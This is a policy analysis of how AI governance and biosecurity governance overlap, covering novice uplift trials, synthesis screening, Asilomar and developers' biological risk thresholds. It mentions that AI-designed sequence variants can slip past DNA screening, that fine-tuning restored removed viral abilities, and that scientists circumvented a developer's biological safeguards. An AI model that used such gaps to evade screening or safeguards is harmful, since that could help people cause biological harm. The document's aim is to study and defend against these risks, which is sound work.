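# Governing AI and biological risks together: shared rules, shared institutions and conflicts

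## Two systems of governance and where they meet

AI governance is the set of rules, tests and institutions through which companies and states try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Biotechnology governance does the same for work on living organisms and the materials that come from them, and it is decades older. The two developed separately but now overlap because AI systems can help people do biology by explaining laboratory methods, predicting the shapes of proteins, proposing new genetic sequences and, in some laboratories, directing the robots that run experiments. These abilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm. For example, software that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a toxin.

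Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release in legitimate biological work. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents, such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. Most worries about AI concern biosecurity. The word "agent" has a different meaning in AI, where it refers to a program that plans and carries out a series of tasks with little supervision.

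### What each system acts on, and who answers for it

AI governance applies mainly to the developer, the organisation that trains a model. Before release, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. If the results reach a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards are due), the developer filters requests and answers, tightens security or limits who gets access. After release, it monitors use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the threshold, but they added the safeguards because they could not rule it out.

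Each company was applying a threshold it had set itself. The Belfer Center's paper on US policy, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, calls these frameworks useful but nonstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Some governments have begun to add legal duties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points to the European Union, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them adversarially and report incidents.

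Biotechnology governance has no such central figure, and a different party is responsible for the material at each step. A laboratory is responsible for containment and for what its staff may do. A funder can attach conditions to its money. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check the order and the customer before making anything, a practice called synthesis screening. Public-health agencies watch for outbreaks and prepare the response. States are responsible for weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, though Chan and colleagues note that the treaty has no verification protocol.

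*The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) describes biological risk as subject to an established governance regime. That is fair in comparison with AI, but the regime has gaps. According to the Belfer Center, US frameworks for synthesis screening cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. Biology therefore does not have a mature, binding system that AI policy can simply join.

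Undheim's literature review also gives a rough idea of how far apart the two fields were. Of the 169 peer-reviewed papers in his sample, 88 discussed risk without explicitly addressing AI. One author chose the sample, and most of it predates the current generation of models, so the figure reflects attention a few years ago. People from both fields now sign the same documents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* was signed by people at Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, as well as people at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

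### Frontier models and biological AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It takes requests in ordinary language and can answer questions about biology, law, programming and other subjects. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biology. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, is the best-known example. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate long stretches of new sequence. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then validated the design experimentally.

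NTI distinguishes two dangers that roughly match these classes. AI could lower the barriers for people who lack knowledge or troubleshooting help, which is mainly a concern with frontier models. It could also increase the most harm an engineered pathogen might do, which is mostly a concern with biological models used by skilled people.

Frontier models and genome models differ more in their safeguards than in their dangers. Developers train frontier models to refuse harmful requests, which requires the model to represent what the user wants. A genome model receives a sequence, with no stated purpose to judge. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety for genome models therefore depends more on measures outside the model, such as choosing training data, controlling access and checking outputs. These measures also have limits. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from the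 training data, but other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further on viral data.

The developers also differ. A few large companies train frontier models, while one survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many biological tools are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor use, withdraw access or filter outputs. Governance built around a few answerable companies therefore fits frontier models much better than biological ones.

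The line between the classes is also blurring. General-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools: a user types a request in plain English and the agent runs the software. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports a growing number of companies that sell biological design through web interfaces, along with dedicated "AI scientist" chatbots. It is unclear how much this helps people without training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on it. Rules that only require each model to be tested alone can miss what an agent and a tool do together.

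### From information to release

Turning an idea into biological harm takes a chain of steps, most of which are also part of legitimate research. The table describes these steps in general terms, with duties adapted from the matrix of responsibilities that Chan and colleagues propose.

| Stage | What happens | Who can act | Which system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Someone gathers and interprets existing knowledge | Developers of frontier models, cloud providers | AI governance |
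| Design | Software predicts or proposes a biological sequence | Developers of biological AI models, holders of biological data | Both in principle, neither firmly |
| Synthetic DNA | A supplier or a benchtop machine makes the material | Synthesis companies, equipment makers | Biotechnology governance |
| Laboratory work | People or robots build, grow and test | Laboratories, funders | Biotechnology governance, and AI governance where an AI agent directs the work |
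| Release and response | A biological agent reaches people, by accident or intent | Public-health agencies | Biotechnology governance |

Completing each stage of the chain takes skill, equipment and materials, and controlled studies so far suggest that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work. The Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own.

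The two systems meet most clearly at DNA synthesis, where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Suppliers can check an order at this point regardless of how the customer got the design. They have largely looked for similarity to known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. AI design tools can produce versions that this comparison may miss. Advances in AI models can therefore weaken suppliers' screening, even though suppliers have no say over the models and the developers have no duty to them.

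The two systems also meet earlier, at the design stage. Pathogen data that a public database holds for disease research becomes training data for AI. In silico research, which scientists do only on a computer, can raise the same questions as laboratory research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a one-page brief for US legislators, proposes extending federal oversight of dual-use research to in silico work and to the private sector. It also proposes a process for deciding whether particularly sensitive datasets should be available only through managed access, under which each user's level of access depends on the risk and on their verified legitimacy.

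The two systems also overlap in automated laboratories. When an AI agent plans an experiment and a robot carries it out, the laboratory's safety officer and the agent's developer share responsibility, but neither has traditionally supervised the other's work. Chan and colleagues would require a complete log of the agent's actions and human authorisation before safety-critical steps.

The two systems conflict less at the last stage, defending people against outbreaks. Outbreak detection, vaccines and better indoor air protect people whether or not AI contributed to an outbreak, and AI can speed up the search for new pathogens in clinical and wastewater samples.

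### What AI governance borrowed from biology

In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The technique was new, and they feared it might make harmless laboratory microbes dangerous. Berg (2004), one of the moratorium's leaders, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers everywhere observed it. From 24 to 27 February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers, officials and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium.

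They decided that the research should continue under strict guidelines. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they adopted two principles. Researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The meeting also set four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* considers its most significant outcome. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines for the research it funded. By Berg's account, scientists then ran hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years with no documented hazard to public health, and avoided restrictive national legislation.

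People concerned about AI took an early interest in Asilomar. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced an investigation by Katja Grace into whether the familiar story of Asilomar was true and what it might teach about AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference on the same site, which produced 23 voluntary "Asilomar AI principles". In March 2023 the institute cited these principles in a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The borrowing from Asilomar was loose, because scientists in 1974 had offered to stop their own experiments, whereas the letter asked AI companies to stop theirs.

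Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the precedent itself. They argue that an invitation-only meeting lets the people who build a technology, and stand to profit from it, decide what counts as a risk, while the public and regulators react afterwards. Some of this criticism comes from inside biology. At a follow-up twenty-five years after the 1975 meeting, participants including veterans of the original concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made its model unsuitable. Berg himself thought the model would fail in disputes with strong economic self-interest. His doubt also applies to AI, where the industry has a strong economic interest in the outcome.

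A narrower problem with applying Asilomar to AI and biology is that the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Berg defends the choice by arguing that such dangers were still remote, while the safety of the planned experiments was urgent. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the meeting alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty states made against such weapons, which took effect a month later, on 26 March 1975. Scientists designed the Asilomar rules to prevent accidents, but the main fear about AI and biology is misuse by individuals or small groups.

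AI governance also borrowed a more technical idea from biosafety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in September 2023, introduced AI safety levels "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. As a model's capabilities pass each threshold, the developer must apply stricter measures. When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it gave the creation of bioweapons by terrorists or states as an example of catastrophic misuse.

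Asilomar's idea of matching containment to estimated risk carries over well to AI, but the risk is harder to estimate. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, whereas a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without having established that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Containment also means something different for AI, because anyone who obtains a model file can copy it. The government sets the biosafety levels, while Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and has revised them several times.

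### Degrees of joining, and the test for a joint agenda

Policymakers can bring the two systems together to different degrees. In the lightest form, each system keeps its own rules and institutions, and officials align them. For example, a model developer's output filter and a DNA supplier's screening software might use the same definition of a sequence of concern, while different bodies supervise the two companies. This takes few resources, but it does not address risks that neither system covers.

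A closer form uses shared instruments, where a single rule, test or institution serves both domains. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks Congress to develop evaluation standards, which could become a shared instrument if AI developers used the results to decide whether to release a model and biosecurity officials used them to decide which risks to prepare for. Someone has to be responsible for such an instrument, pay for it and keep it current with both fields.

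The closest form is a single authority that sets priorities for both AI and biotechnology and can trade one against the other. The Belfer Center's proposal is nearly as broad, but does not put everything under one body. It includes licensed auditors for frontier models, universal synthesis screening, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment and a national system for detecting outbreaks. Chan and colleagues argue for coordinated safeguards across many actors over reliance on any single institution, which counts against a single authority. An advantage of a single authority is that it would be solely responsible for the gap between a model's developer and a DNA supplier.

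A joint agenda is a set of recommendations for AI and biotechnology designed as one package. It improves both domains if it reduces biological risk, improves the governance of AI beyond biology too, and leaves neither domain worse off overall. Universal synthesis screening could substantially reduce biological risk without improving the governance of AI used for hacking or fraud, so it would be good biosecurity policy but no argument for a joint agenda. Independent audits of frontier models are a stronger argument, provided that the auditors also examine dangers unrelated to pathogens.

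The condition about losses rules out a package that helps one side at the other's expense. Indiscriminate limits on biological models would slow work on vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance, which Chan and colleagues consider a form of biosecurity. An AI regulator that assigned most of its testers to biology would have fewer for everything else. These losses are hard to weigh against the gains because, unlike a delayed vaccine, a prevented attack is not visible.

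## Deciding which risks need a joint rule

AI now has some connection to almost every biological risk that policymakers discuss, so a joint agenda could grow until it contained all of biosecurity. Most of these risks do not need a joint rule. Someone designing an agenda can find the ones that do by taking the chain from information to release one step at a time and asking three questions:

1. Difficulty: does AI change how hard the step is, and for whom?
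2. Control: who is in a position to block it?
3. Dependence: does that control fail unless the other system also acts?

A risk calls for a joint rule only when controls in one field depend on controls in the other. If AI makes a step much easier but the model's developer can block the misuse without help, an AI rule is enough. If AI makes no difference to a step, the existing biotechnology rule may still be too weak, but that is a reason to strengthen it whether or not anyone regulates AI.

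Every control fails sometimes, so "fail" needs a narrow meaning here. A control depends on the other system if the responsible party could do its job properly and still miss the danger because it lacks information or authority that only the other side has. A DNA supplier that checks none of its orders does not meet this test, because a legal duty to check would fix the problem and an AI developer could not.

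Difficulty is the question with the most research behind it, and probably the most disagreement.

### What the studies measured

Search engines, textbooks and videos already help people do biology, so a study of uplift has to measure what AI adds to them. As Chan and colleagues recount, a classroom exercise at MIT first raised concern when chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. OpenAI then tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy from using GPT-4 compared with the internet alone. RAND, a US research institute, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that people produced with and without AI. The models tested are now several generations old, so these studies are useful as history but are weak evidence about current systems.

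Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that testers can rerun on every new model, provide the evidence that is easiest to gather. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out openly hazardous material. A model or person must pick out every correct statement from a list to score on a question, which helps explain why even specialists score low. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to Chan and colleagues, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. In April 2026 SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, scored a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, above every expert who had taken it.

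These scores show how well a model answers well-formed questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a more recent model, therefore treats the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks because models scored below experts. This no longer works now that models score higher, although a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous in someone's hands.

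In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can get this knowledge out of a model. They gave participants biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one coding task each, under one of the two conditions.

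With AI, novices' accuracy in the study rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is more than three times as high but still means that most answers were wrong. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they grow faster than accuracy does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7%, passing the 22.2% baseline of experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

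That is a large effect, though only ten people produced the results on the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing language models. One exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone in that task had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the benefit of AI, which was help in finding the right knowledge, although they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

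Government testers found a gain of similar size in a task closer to laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute graded the protocols against a rubric and checked a selection of them in a laboratory. The non-experts only wrote the protocols, so the result does not show that they could have followed them.

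### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do hands-on biology work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

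For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols or human help. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

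The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of AI, because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval is therefore wide, and the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold.

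The finer measures suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model they fitted afterwards to all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

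The result surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, though there were only 17 of them. Expertise in the work does not seem to help much in predicting how well beginners will do it.

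Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence is more than a year old, and models change every few months. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. METR, whose commentary comes from a member of the trial's team, proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

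Some unpublished evidence is less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that internal studies at the UK institute found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. The institute has said it aims to release more of these results. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether its tasks were easier, its models better or its participants better trained than those in the published trial.

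### Why computer and laboratory results differ

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. A benchmark gives credit for each right answer, whereas the laboratory endpoint required success on three long tasks. The benchmark's odds ratio and the laboratory study's ratio of success rates are on different scales, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing them directly.

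How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Specialists write benchmark questions in the vocabulary of their field, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong. In the computer study, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model to diagnose it.

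Poor use of AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people who used it most were no better at growing cells. The models also frequently suggested the wrong fragments and reagents for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were right about equally often.

The cause of the gap matters for policy because it affects how long the gap will last. If novices use AI badly, the gap will narrow as they get used to it and as companies build easier tools, even if the models stay the same. If the models' mistakes are the main obstacle, better models will narrow it. Only a gap that comes from physical skill is likely to last, though robots could eventually close it. A policymaker can reasonably treat the laboratory trial as an estimate for unskilled people in 2025, and the benchmarks as a warning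 about what more capable users could obtain.

### How much laboratory skill still protects

Biologists call the physical part tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and cannot easily write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If it matters as much as many of them believe, a model that can supply everything in the literature still cannot turn a beginner into a virologist.

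The low completion rates support this view, as does the finding that both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do something. The conditions were also generous, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine their separate tasks into one project.

Others think biologists overrate this barrier. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that argues studies like the laboratory trial understate the risk. It reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Accurate instructions remove one reason for failure, but they do not show that an inexperienced person would carry them out successfully.

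The trial's details partly support the sceptics. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the AI group struggled with it partly because the models gave wrong information. Tacit skill may therefore have protected less than the 5.2% figure suggests, since some of the protection may have come from the models' bad advice.

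Bad advice from AI is the less reliable barrier. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Chan and colleagues report that, on one set of computer tasks, every AI agent tested did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Progress is uneven, though. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could retrieve the necessary sequences but still struggled to put a complete design together.

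Automation could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following code written by an OpenAI model. Another system, BioMARS, used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. These results suggest that access to a robot may one day matter more than hands-on practice, but they come from routine procedures in well-equipped laboratories and do not show that a novice could get a robot to carry out an entire project.

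A lack of laboratory skill probably still stops most beginners who work alone, which is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of danger. It is a much weaker reason to delay safeguards that take years to build, because nobody knows how long this barrier will last.

### Novices, organised groups, insiders and states

The laboratory trial tested beginners working alone, but a rule may need to stop very different people. METR acknowledges that the trial directly addresses only one kind of threat. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run because experts are scarce, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

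People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Chan and colleagues think this is likely, but there is little direct evidence. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, though nearly all the participants were beginners, so their experience hardly varied.

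Companies' own assessments are more cautious about skilled users. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up experts. SecureBio reached a similar view of the pre-release GPT-5.5. The model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, which probably limits how useful it is to novices. An experienced person could still use it to find bottlenecks in a research plan or choose design software.

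Organised groups can divide the work. If one member already knows how to run a laboratory, the group can use AI for everything else, so the trial's low completion rate is weak evidence that such a group would fail. Members can also pool money and equipment, which the trial supplied to all participants.

Insiders, who already have legitimate access to a laboratory, a dataset or a model, may need little help from AI. They also weaken any rule that relies on identity checks, because a researcher with a real post at a real institution will pass. A joint rule that lets AI companies and DNA suppliers share customer verification could make this worse if a single approval gave someone access to both AI models and DNA.

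It is also hard to tell users who intend harm from those who are impatient with safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported people circumventing the biological safeguards on its models. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they intended harm. A person's intent can't be established from their scientific credentials or from an attempt to evade a filter.

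States already have specialists, laboratories and private data, so AI probably improves their abilities by a smaller proportion. Chan and colleagues point out that a small improvement to a large programme could still matter more in absolute terms. A supplier's customer check or a company's usage policy will not stop a government that has its own synthesis machines and can train or copy a model. Treaties, intelligence and export controls are more relevant to this threat, and a domestic joint rule should not be credited with reducing it.

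An assessment of how much an AI model reduces the difficulty of a biological attack has to specify the actor, because the same model might make gathering information much easier for a novice, shorten the design stage for a trained group and barely help an insider who already has a pathogen.

### Assigning each step

It is easier to establish who controls a step than how difficult the step is, but the party best able to block it often has no duty to do so. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, the synthesis screening policy of November 2026 places responsibility on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. A separate policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. The policy covers work that starts from a computer-generated design, but it generally does not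 prohibit research that stays on the computer. Rule designers should therefore record who could block each step as well as who is required to.

The table applies the three questions to the chain and splits laboratory work by who directs it. The answers on dependence are judgements that no trial has tested.

| Step | Does AI make it easier? | Who can block it? | Does that control fail alone? | Rules needed |
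|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, for novices on computer tasks | Developers of frontier models | No, while the developer controls access | AI |
| Design | Yes for skilled users; little evidence on novices | Developers of biological AI models, holders of pathogen data | Yes: others can use public data to restore abilities that a developer removed | Both |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, where redesigned sequences escape checks | DNA suppliers, equipment makers | Yes: suppliers need to know what design tools can produce | Both |
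| Laboratory work directed by people | Perhaps modestly for novices; unclear for experts | Laboratories, funders | No | Biotechnology |
| Laboratory work directed by an AI agent | Yes for some routine tasks; unknown for whole projects | The laboratory's operator, the agent's developer | Yes, where different organisations run the two | Both |
| Release and response | The uplift trials did not test this | Public-health agencies | No | Biotechnology |

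The information row stays with AI rules even for open-weight models. Developers give up control of a model when they release its weights, and no laboratory or DNA supplier can restore that control, so the remedy is a rule about when to release weights. Later steps in the chain may still catch the user, but they would need to do so whether the information came from a model or a library. Safeguards may be poor even while the developer has control. In the 2025 computer study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Poor safeguards are a reason for stricter AI rules rather than a joint rule.

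Assessing each step separately can miss a gain that is spread across them. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high, even though no single step looked alarming. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold gain for their three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so their data do not show this compounding. The difficulty question is still worth asking about the whole chain as well as each step.

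The row on AI-directed laboratory work shows how to apply the questions. Suppose a company lets customers run experiments on its robots over the internet, and a customer plans a project with an AI agent from a different company. The answer to the question about difficulty is a provisional yes. Demonstrations with robots suggest that the agent could make routine procedures easier for someone without laboratory skills, but whether it could help such a person complete a whole project is unknown.

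Both companies have some control, since the laboratory's operator can refuse a run and the agent's developer can stop the agent. But each may depend on the other for the information it needs to recognise a dangerous project. The operator receives instructions for one run at a time, and each run may look ordinary. The project's purpose may appear only in the developer's record of the customer's conversation with the agent. The developer cannot tell what is in the samples or whether anyone ran the experiment. This step needs a joint rule because both companies could follow their own rules carefully and still miss a dangerous project.

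The joint rule can be limited to closing this gap. The operator needs to see enough of the agent's record to understand the project before approving it, and the developer needs to know when an operator refuses a run on safety grounds. Neither need requires a single regulator for AI and biotechnology, or a licence for every laboratory robot.

Other arrangements might not need a joint rule. If the operator reviewed each customer's whole project before the first run, it might learn all it needed without the developer's help. If a university ran both the agent and the robots, its biosafety committee could demand the records, and a biotechnology rule would be enough. In any of these arrangements, an employee with authority to approve runs could get around the checks, so the laboratory would also need a second person to approve sensitive work.

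## Testing AI models against biological risk thresholds

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could help someone cause a biological disaster. DNA suppliers need much of the same information to decide what to screen for, and public-health agencies need it to decide what to prepare for. One evaluation can serve all of them if its designers first choose the harm they want to prevent, then identify the abilities that would contribute to it, set a threshold, run the test, let outsiders check the result and attach safeguards to it.

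### From a harm to a testable ability

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that biologists have already done much of the work for the first two steps. Scientists and officials have spent decades reviewing which experiments could cause a disaster through accident or misuse. US policy condensed their conclusions into seven categories, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct one. For each category, the paper lists AI abilities that could contribute to the same result.

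They would restrict testing to abilities that could lead to a pandemic or to comparable harm in animals, plants or the environment. Nobody can test a model for every way it might contribute to a biological accident or crime, and they think trying to do so would hold back too much research. They also leave the user's intent out of their definition, so the same test can inform both biosafety and biosecurity. They reject the question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" because it is ambiguous and makes little sense for models that do not work in ordinary language.

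Biosecurity rules have often relied on lists of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but a model might help with something that no list contains. Pannu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test models' abilities, while keeping lists to control access to physical organisms. Under this approach, AI evaluators and DNA suppliers that screen orders can exchange information, but they will define danger differently.

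One ability that can be tested is predicting which changes would let a virus escape existing immunity. A tester can compare a model's predictions with variants that have already appeared, so the test requires no new virus. Someone could misuse this ability, but vaccine makers need it to decide which variants to prepare for. A high score would justify a closer look at who can use the model but would be a poor reason to withdraw it from everyone.

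The dual-use categories fit biological AI models better than they fit chatbots. The categories describe changes to an organism, whereas the main worry about chatbots is practical help for novices. In the mapping that Pannu and colleagues propose, step-by-step help appears only under recreating extinct agents. They also acknowledge that the old categories may miss dangers from combining several AI tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) partly addresses this gap by focusing on tools that materially contribute to biological design or experimental planning, especially when an AI agent operates them. It gives less attention to tools for quality control and harmless classification.

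### Where developers set the line

In March 2024, when Pannu and colleagues reviewed what 12 leading developers had made public, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for biological risk. Six had published nothing about how they tested for it. Under one of Anthropic's thresholds, the company would consult experts if using the model made people below expert level more than 25% more accurate on a set of advanced questions than using Google alone. Such a threshold can be ambiguous, because a rise from 20% to 26% of questions is a gain of 30% in relative terms but only six percentage points.

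Both companies now describe whom the model could help and what it could help them do. The OpenAI levels in the table come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model enables |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
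| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Developing novel weapons, with the model replacing world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention |

CB-1 and High describe nearly the same danger, so they are a sensible starting point for a common standard, though the differing baselines would need attention first. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas the uplift trials compared it with the internet at the time of each trial. A model could therefore provide meaningful help by OpenAI's definition but add little to what people can already find.

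Anthropic now routinely applies its lower level, CB-1. In April 2026 it published a system card, an account of how a developer tested a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on that card, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections.

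The harder judgement now is whether a model crosses CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model with different safeguards as Fable 5, which is for general access, and Mythos 5. According to the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

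Whether such a model crosses the threshold depends on the exact wording, which Anthropic had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its best specialist might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

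Anthropic has also moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds. *Section 2*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, describes more emphasis on overall assessments of risk since version 3.0 of the company's policy in February 2026. These can include evidence that no single score captures, but they are harder to use outside the company because a regulator cannot easily attach a legal duty to a developer's overall judgment. Pannu and colleagues want thresholds fixed before testing, with a specified response to each. That is the better choice for a shared instrument, and someone other than the developer should control the wording.

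### Which models have to take the test

Regulators also need a way to decide which models to test. They have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model, because developers can calculate it before training begins. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

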